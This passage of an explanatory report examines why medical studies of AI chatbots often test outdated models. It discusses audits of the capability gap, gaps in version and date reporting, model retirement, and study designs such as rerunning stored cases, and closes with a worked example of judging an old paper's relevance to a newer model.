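| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

With an earlier test date, the frontier model used for comparison is weaker, so the gap is smaller. The values in both columns stay above zero, but the median gap varies almost fourfold.

The 180-day figure comes from the typical time between submission and publication, so using it assumes that researchers run their tests on the day they submit. Many medical researchers finish testing much earlier. The doctors in the first GPT-4 trial took part about ten months before the trial was published, and the last participant in the Oxford trial finished nearly 16 months before publication. For journal articles, the true gap on the test date is therefore probably smaller than the main estimate. For preprints it may be larger, because researchers can post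 results soon after a test.

In the 746 papers that stated a test date and had the necessary scores, the median gap was 3.52 points. That is close to the result for an assumed interval of a year, so a year may be typical. But these papers may not be representative. For instance, 28% of medical papers stated the date, compared with 5% of programming papers.

The estimates of 3.52 and 10.45 points are both meant to describe the gap when researchers ran their tests. The gap is larger by the time a paper is published, and is roughly the 14.84 points estimated without an interval.

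The model ages in Gabashvili's study provide a rough check on Gringras and Salahshoor's result. The median age of a model at submission was 299 days. At 12.5 points a year, the frontier rises by about 10 points in that time, close to the 10.45 points that Gringras and Salahshoor found by in effect assuming that models were tested at submission. The match is partly luck, since the two samples differ and many of the tested models were not at the frontier even when new.

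### The effect of unversioned "ChatGPT"

Gringras and Salahshoor counted another 2,659 papers that mentioned "ChatGPT" without a version. Their main analysis assumes the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, whatever the paper's date. Other assumptions about the version give smaller gaps.

| What "ChatGPT" without a version counts as | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.45 |
| A model that depends on the test date, such as GPT-4o after its release | 9.01 |
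| Nothing (these papers are left out) | 7.49 |
| The best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, including paid plans | 2.21 |

The last treatment is implausibly generous, because many researchers used the free version. The main treatment is too harsh. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual model, and the assumption made the gap too large in 119 of them and got it right in the other 70. The treatment by date makes the gap too small, because in 46 of the 75 papers with tests after GPT-4o's release, researchers had used an older model.

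The label "ChatGPT" also makes old models look more common than they are. The main analysis lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026. Only 207 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others just said "ChatGPT". The same confusion could have inflated the count of medical trials that tested discontinued models.

Each of these estimates changes only one assumption. If most tests took place a year before publication and many "ChatGPT" papers used a newer model than GPT-3.5, the true gap could be smaller than either change alone implies. The evidence that the typical paper tests a model behind the frontier is therefore much better than the evidence for how far behind it is.

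### Slow review, cost, access and choice of model

Journalists and doctors often blame academic publishing for the delay. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) points to the time that study, writing and peer review take, and Vinay Prasad made the same complaint about the comparison of general and specialised chatbots. Review can be slow. *Manuscript reviews* reports that articles in one issue of a hip surgery journal took an average of 221 days from submission to acceptance, and another 35 to appear online. For one article, the editors had to invite ten reviewers to get two useful reviews.

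But faster review would not solve most of the problem, because 74% of the articles whose tested model had a known successor were submitted after that successor came out. Preprints don't wait for journal review, yet they also test older models than their quick release would suggest. In Gabashvili's sample, the newest model in a preprint had a median age of 218 days when the preprint was posted. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

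Authors could use the review period to add a newer model, as the NYU team did when it compared general chatbots with tools for doctors, but few seem to. Only 11 of the 556 articles in Gabashvili's sample with a submission date included a model released after submission, and only three of Iacono's 40 items clearly repeated a test on a successor model.

The months before submission include ethical approval, recruitment, testing, grading and writing. After adjusting for other features of the papers, Gabashvili found no significant link between the age of the models and either the use of human graders or the complexity of the design, although both might be expected to lengthen a study and so make its models older. But the type of grader was known for only 40% of the papers in that analysis, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

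The choice of model also matters. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers, nearly a third of those with a gap score, for which a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within about three months of the one tested. In 2,588 of these papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger one was GPT-4. Some of these are the uncertain "ChatGPT" papers, but slow publishing can't explain the rest, because GPT-4 was already available on the estimated test date.

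Cost may explain why many of those researchers didn't use GPT-4, which at first was available in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers. For a test of 50 written cases, a subscription costs little compared with the researchers' time. Cost matters more in a study that collects thousands of long answers or gives hundreds of clinicians a chatbot for months.

Researchers sometimes can't get access to a model even if they can pay for it. Australian researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia, and a hospital may let researchers send patient records only to models it has approved. Some teams have good reasons to test an old model, such as repeating an earlier study or evaluating the model their hospital uses.

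None of the audits measured how much cost or access contributes to the delay. That would require asking researchers when and why they chose their model. The dates in published papers show that peer review is not the main cause, but they don't show how much of the remaining delay comes from slow research, limited access or habit.

### Whether an older model makes a finding wrong

Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for the idea, often suspected by critics of this research, that pessimistic results come from weak models. They predicted in advance that, if this were true, papers with negative conclusions would have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. In the 12,660 papers they tested, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

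Papers that praise chatbots and papers that criticise them are about equally far behind, but this overall result may combine opposite patterns. Negative papers had a gap 0.90 points larger in journal articles and 1.72 points smaller in arXiv preprints. Gringras and Salahshoor ran many such breakdowns without correcting for their number, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even the larger difference is small compared with the typical gap.

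This comparison can't show whether any particular result would change with a newer model. The researchers compared different papers on different tasks, and a paper with negative results may have used a harder task. They didn't repeat any of the experiments on newer models, and they write that a result isn't necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier.

The capability gap also can't be converted into a difference in diagnostic accuracy. The Epoch index draws on benchmarks of programming, mathematics, general knowledge, writing and work as an agent, so a model trained specially for medicine may score low on it and still diagnose well. For a general model, a ten-point gap could mean many more missed diagnoses or hardly any more, depending on how difficult the cases are.

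Iacono treats a model's age and whether a claim still holds as separate questions. GPT-3's triage score on the 48 vignettes will always be true of GPT-3, but the broader claim that chatbots triage no better than laypeople with a search engine no longer held when researchers tested 2024 models on the same cases. On the neurology board questions, ChatGPT-4o's score still predicted ChatGPT-5's fairly well.

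## Reporting and study designs that keep results usable

To find out whether an old result still holds, a reader needs to know which model the researchers tested, when they tested it and with what settings. Many papers don't give these details. Among medical papers that name a family of models in the title or abstract, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 67.8% gave at least one detail such as a version, an access date or a setting. Only 50% of randomised trials did, the lowest rate for any type of study that collects its own data.

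### Details missing from papers

The 67.8% figure may greatly overstate the share of papers that identify the exact release, because it includes papers that give an access date but no version. It may also understate that share, because it comes from titles and abstracts, and some papers may give the version only in the methods section. Reporting has improved, from 38.4% of papers in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026.

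Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of papers from medicine and several other fields.

| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Test date (medical papers only) | 28% |
| Reasoning on or off, for models that can reason | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Use of tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The reasoning mode can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-4o scored 19 percentage points higher on the hospital admission records with reasoning than without. If the researchers had published only one score and left out the mode, readers could not have known which configuration it described.

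Other audits differ widely on how often researchers report the model version. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies, 60 of which covered diagnosis. Ko and colleagues, whose audit Gringras and Salahshoor cite, examined 159 papers in leading medical journals. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises an audit of 246 radiology studies.

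| Audit | Period | Gave the version | Gave the test date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | To October 2023 | 0.7% | Under 40% |
| Ko and colleagues | November 2022 to June 2024 | 96.9% | 50.9% |
| Radiology audit | November 2022 to December 2024 | 27.6% | 35.8% |

The auditors probably defined "version" differently. One team may accept "GPT-4", while another wants the dated release or a full description. A date leaves less room for interpretation, and the figures for dates are much closer together. Huo and colleagues also found that 121 of the 137 studies didn't explain their choice of model, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had picked an older one on purpose.

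### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Authors who name the model in the methods section may still leave it out of the conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts across all fields (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) contain a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

That estimate includes a correction for labelling errors. Their program put about 42% of abstracts in this group. Compared with labels that two people had agreed on, it recognised roughly 75% of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the specific ones. If p is the true share, then

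0.42 = 0.75p + 0.05(1 − p)

and p is about 0.53. The published calculation is more detailed but gives nearly the same answer. The two people didn't always agree, however, and using only one person's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%.

A general conclusion can be justified. Testing 21 models from five companies gives better grounds for one than testing GPT-4o alone, but the audit counts both conclusions the same way. Still, the problem is growing, since the odds of a paper drawing a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

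Suppose a paper from October 2026 ends with this invented conclusion:

> AI is not accurate enough to diagnose the cause of a headache.

The authors could have written:

> In March 2025, GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33 of 60 written headache cases. We used OpenAI's programming interface with a plain prompt and no web search. Neurologists averaged 48 of 60. We did not test newer models, models that reason before they answer, or conversations with patients.

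A conclusion about chatbots in general is a claim about every model, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released while the paper was in review. A conclusion limited to the named model that was tested will still be true after all of those models have gone out of use, and a doctor who reads only the abstract can see that it is about an old model.

### Retired models and undocumented updates

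Even a precisely described test can't be repeated if the model is no longer available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this happens. They used GPT-4o to find the models named in PubMed abstracts, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common ones. Counting each model once per paper, they found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

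In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model or planned to do so within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out. In an extreme case, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after that.

The 41.6% figure is already out of date because OpenAI hadn't announced a date for GPT-4o, which accounts for 1,318 mentions, when Wolfrath and colleagues collected the dates. OpenAI has since set it for 14 January 2027. Counting all of those mentions would raise the share to 56%, but the true figure is a little lower because some of the papers came out more than two years before that date. The count excludes papers that named only "ChatGPT".

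Once a company retires a model, nobody can try a different prompt on it or test it on new cases alongside a newer model, though its published score isn't wrong as a result. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, and Wolfrath and colleagues want authors to archive the model files with the paper. Only 12.2% of mentions were of such models. But open-weight models tend to be weaker than frontier models, so the results of a repeatable study may apply less to the best chatbots available.

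A model can also change while it is still available. Health Imaging's *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models* describes a study in which Mitul Gupta and colleagues gave four chatbots the same radiology exam questions every month from November 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 averaged 78%, but its accuracy fell by about 8% over the period. Claude's accuracy rose by 3%, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard went up and down.

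These models are now obsolete, and the experiment can't show why their scores changed. The companies may have updated the models without saying so, but chatbots' answers also vary at random. Researchers can tell these two causes apart by asking each question several times on the same day. If scores differ much more between months than within a day, chance is an unlikely explanation.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that researchers who test a continuously updated product report the developer's version label, the exact date range and any changes the developer announced during the study. They should also keep transcripts so others can examine or regrade the answers once the model is no longer available.

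The exact test date is especially useful when the developer doesn't disclose the model. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* tested the free and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and reported the subscription and the date, 1 May 2026, without guessing which model each version used. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new model that same month, so if the paper had reported only "May 2026", readers couldn't have used OpenAI's release notes to work out which model the free version had used.

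### What the reporting guidelines require

Several groups have written checklists for authors. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) developed CHART with 531 clinicians, researchers, editors and others, and published it in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. Ko and colleagues used another checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, in their audit. Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a third, VERSIO-AI.

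| | Version | Test date | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | Name, version, and date of release or last update | Day, month and year, with city and country | Prompts, means of access and use of separate chats, but no item on reasoning mode or web search |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Version and training cutoff | Date of the queries | Exact prompt, randomness and web access |
| VERSIO-AI | Exact identifier from the provider | Date or range of dates | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, prompting, sampling and number of runs |

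*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists it for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model. STARD-AI is for diagnostic accuracy studies of any kind of AI system, so it suits research like the Boston emergency study, which compared a model's answers with patients' final diagnoses.

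Researchers differ on how much TRIPOD-LLM requires. Bin Tareaf and colleagues list it among the guidelines that already require authors to identify the model. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that neither TRIPOD-LLM nor STARD-AI covers the details that define a configuration, such as the exact release, test date, reasoning mode and tools. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they want other guidelines to adopt the items in VERSIO-AI.

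Of the established guidelines for ordinary tests of chatbots on written cases, CHART has the most precise requirements for reporting dates, but an author could complete it without reporting whether the model used reasoning or web search. A group of its developers reviews the evidence every six months and could add these items. CHART doesn't apply to randomised trials, but an older guideline for those, CONSORT-AI, requires authors to report the algorithm's version.

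Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that omits the exact model version, the reasoning mode (if there is one), or a statement of whether the paper is about the best models or a cheaper tier. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to most papers. The separate VERSIO-AI specification instead requires the version and the test date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. For products like ChatGPT, the date seems essential, because it may be the only way to find out which model was in use.

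Authors can follow a reporting guideline and still leave out details. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of dental questions, follows the CHART guideline and reports the three days of testing and the country. It identifies DeepSeek's model by its dated release but OpenAI's only as "GPT-4o", a name that covers several releases.

It is too early to say how much the checklists improve reporting. TRIPOD-LLM came out as a preprint in July 2024 and in a journal in January 2025, after the period that the radiology audit covered. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* points out that the gaps in radiology papers persisted after the July 2024 release, and suggests that journals may need to make checklists compulsory. But many papers from late 2024 were probably finished before their writers could have seen the guideline.

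### Rerunning stored cases

Even a well-reported test of GPT-4o measures only GPT-4o. The simplest way to keep a result current is to store the cases, prompt and marking rules, and rerun the test whenever a company releases a new model. The test with the neurology questions and the one with the 48 vignettes from the GPT-3 study both worked roughly like this, and CPC-Bench, the benchmark built from the *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences, has a public leaderboard for this purpose. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* compares the answers ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek gave to one set of questions in 2025 and again in 2026. The questions came from a clinical guideline, so the study doesn't test diagnosis, but the same design would work for one that did.

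Marking the answers takes most of the work. With 60 cases and three runs of each, a new model produces 180 answers. If two physicians each spend three minutes on every answer, they need a combined 18 hours per model. An LLM judge would take less of the physicians' time, but its developer may retire it too.

Physicians' marking standards can also drift from year to year. To check for this, researchers can mix some of the old model's stored answers with the new model's and have the physicians mark them all without knowing which model wrote each one. If the old answers get higher marks than they did the first time, part of the new model's apparent improvement comes from more lenient marking.

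The design's weaknesses grow with time. The cases may enter the training data of later models, and scores may approach the maximum, as they have on MedQA. Medical advice also changes, so an answer that was right in 2025 may be wrong by 2028.

### New and unpublished cases

Cases that have never been public reduce the risk of contamination. The trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues used six such cases, and other researchers later gave them to o1-preview. The trial used only six partly because good cases take a lot of work. Clinicians have to write or select them, remove anything that could identify a patient and agree on a reference standard.

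Cases kept off the internet may still end up in training data, because researchers have to enter them into a model to test it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and colleagues, who estimated that studies of ChatGPT had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models within a year. Researchers can lower the risk with a contract that bars the company from training on the data, or avoid it by running an open-weight model on a hospital's own computers.

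When researchers keep their test cases secret, readers can't check whether the cases were fair or the reference answers correct. Researchers could publish each set of cases once they have a replacement, and run the same unchanged model on both sets to compare their difficulty.

### Old and new models in one study

Researchers can include an older model in every test of a new one. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* compares the diagnostic accuracy of R1, from January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. But the models come from different companies, so a difference between them can't be attributed to age alone. Testing a series from one company, like the four ChatGPT models in the neurology test, shows progress more clearly.

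Researchers can also add a model while a study is under way. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* was planned in October 2024 as a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but it added DeepSeek's model and Grok-3 when they attracted wide interest in early 2025. That study was about summaries of medical evidence, not diagnosis, but adding a model to a diagnostic study would also mean collecting and marking more answers. Researchers who have already seen some results might add only models that suit their argument, so they should decide in advance which releases to include.

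An overlapping model can link studies that used different cases. Take two invented studies, one with easy cases and one with hard ones:

| | Old model | Middle model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, easy cases | 60% | 75% | Not tested |
| Study B, hard cases | Not tested | 50% | 70% |

Someone who compared 60% with 70% would underestimate the progress, because the new model faced harder cases. The middle model makes a fairer comparison possible. In study B, the odds of a correct answer were 50/50, or 1, for the middle model and 70/30, or about 2.33, for the new one. In study A, the middle model's odds were 75/25, or 3. If the new model has the same advantage on easy cases, its odds there would be

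3 × 2.33 = 7

which corresponds to an accuracy of 87.5%. The estimate depends on the assumption that the advantage is the same on both kinds of case, and errors build up as the chain of studies gets longer. It also requires the middle model to have been the same release, with the same settings, in both studies.

### Preprints with dated updates

A preprint lets authors add results without waiting for a journal. Liévin and colleagues added results on MedQA this way, and the Boston team added results on its emergency patients. Bin Tareaf and colleagues went further and published the code that collects, sorts and analyses the papers in their survey of the medical literature, so anyone can update the results.

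Automatic updates are cheap when a program does all the work, including marking the answers. If doctors have to do the marking, someone has to keep paying them long after the original grant has run out. Researchers also usually get more credit for a new paper than for another update to an old one.

Readers also need to check which version of a paper they are citing. Someone who cites the first version of the Boston preprint, for example, may repeat the word "superhuman", which the authors have since dropped. Such mistakes would be less likely if papers gave the model and test date next to each result, as well as the date on the first page.

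### Trials in which the model can be replaced

Randomised trials are the hardest studies to keep up to date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either choose the newest model when they register the trial and adapt later, or treat the model as a replaceable part of what they are testing. With the second approach, the trial would measure the effect of a way of working, such as having a program check a clinician's notes and warn of possible errors, using any model that meets an agreed standard.

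Penda Health's AI Consult could be tested this way, with Penda changing the underlying model but keeping the alerts and coaching the same. But both published studies used GPT-4o throughout, so they don't show how well a replacement would work in practice.

The main drawback of changing models during a trial is that it requires more patients. In the 2026 trial, the 95% interval for the odds ratio for treatment failure ran from 0.55 to 1.08. If Penda had changed models halfway through, each model would have had about half the data and, with the same odds ratio, an interval of roughly 0.48 to 1.24. Matching the original precision for each model would have taken about twice as many patients.

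A seasonal illness could also make one model look better if patients who came in May got the old model and those who came in July got the new one. The researchers would therefore have to keep assigning some clinicians to work without the tool throughout the trial, and compare each model's results with those of the clinicians who worked without it in the same weeks. They could also test each new model on a stored set of cases before switching to it, and keep the old model if the new one missed more emergencies. Even so, the trial's overall result, like that of a review that pools several models, might not be true of any one model.

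### Reading a 2026 paper on a 2024 model

Suppose a doctor finds the invented headache paper and wants to know what it implies about GPT-6.2 Astra. The paper's gap between testing and publication is long but realistic. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, the study of dental questions, reports tests from July 2025 and includes a web link accessed in September 2026.

| What to check | In the headache paper | What it means for a current model |
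|---|---|---|
| Was the model among the best at the time? | No. GPT-4o dated from 2024, and o1 was already out by March 2025 | A stronger model might have scored higher even then |
| How long before publication was the test? | 19 months | "Current AI" in the paper means AI in early 2025 |
| What were the settings? | Plain prompt, no reasoning, no web search | The configuration may differ as well as the model |
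| What counted as correct? | The right diagnosis in first place | The full lists may show whether GPT-4o missed diseases or only ranked them too low |
| How many cases were there? | 60, so the 95% interval for 55% runs from 42% to 67% | A small difference in a newer model's score could be due to chance |
| Where did the cases come from? | A public teaching website | A newer model may have seen the answers in training |
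| Who supplied the facts? | The authors, in a complete written case | The score says little about patients who describe their own symptoms |
| Has anyone tested a newer model on these cases? | No | The doctor has no direct evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra |

The doctor can rely on the paper for how well GPT-4o and the neurologists did on these cases, but would need a new test to conclude that AI isn't accurate enough.

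If the cases and prompt are available, the doctor's hospital can run both models until OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o in January. If GPT-4o gets 34 of the 60 cases right, close to its original score, and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 55, GPT-4o's result would suggest that the hospital has reproduced the original method. Contamination could still explain some of the newer model's lead.

The hospital therefore adds 20 recent cases of its own that have never been public. GPT-4o gets 11 right and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 17. If the newer model solved all 11 of the cases that the older one did, the two differ on six cases, all in the newer model's favour. Two equally good models would split six such cases that unevenly only about 3% of the time. In that case, the lead is unlikely to come only from memorised answers or chance, and the paper's conclusion no longer holds for this model on written cases like these.

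If the authors haven't released the cases, the hospital can still test both models on cases of its own. Without a new test, the doctor shouldn't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would score 55% or match the neurologists.
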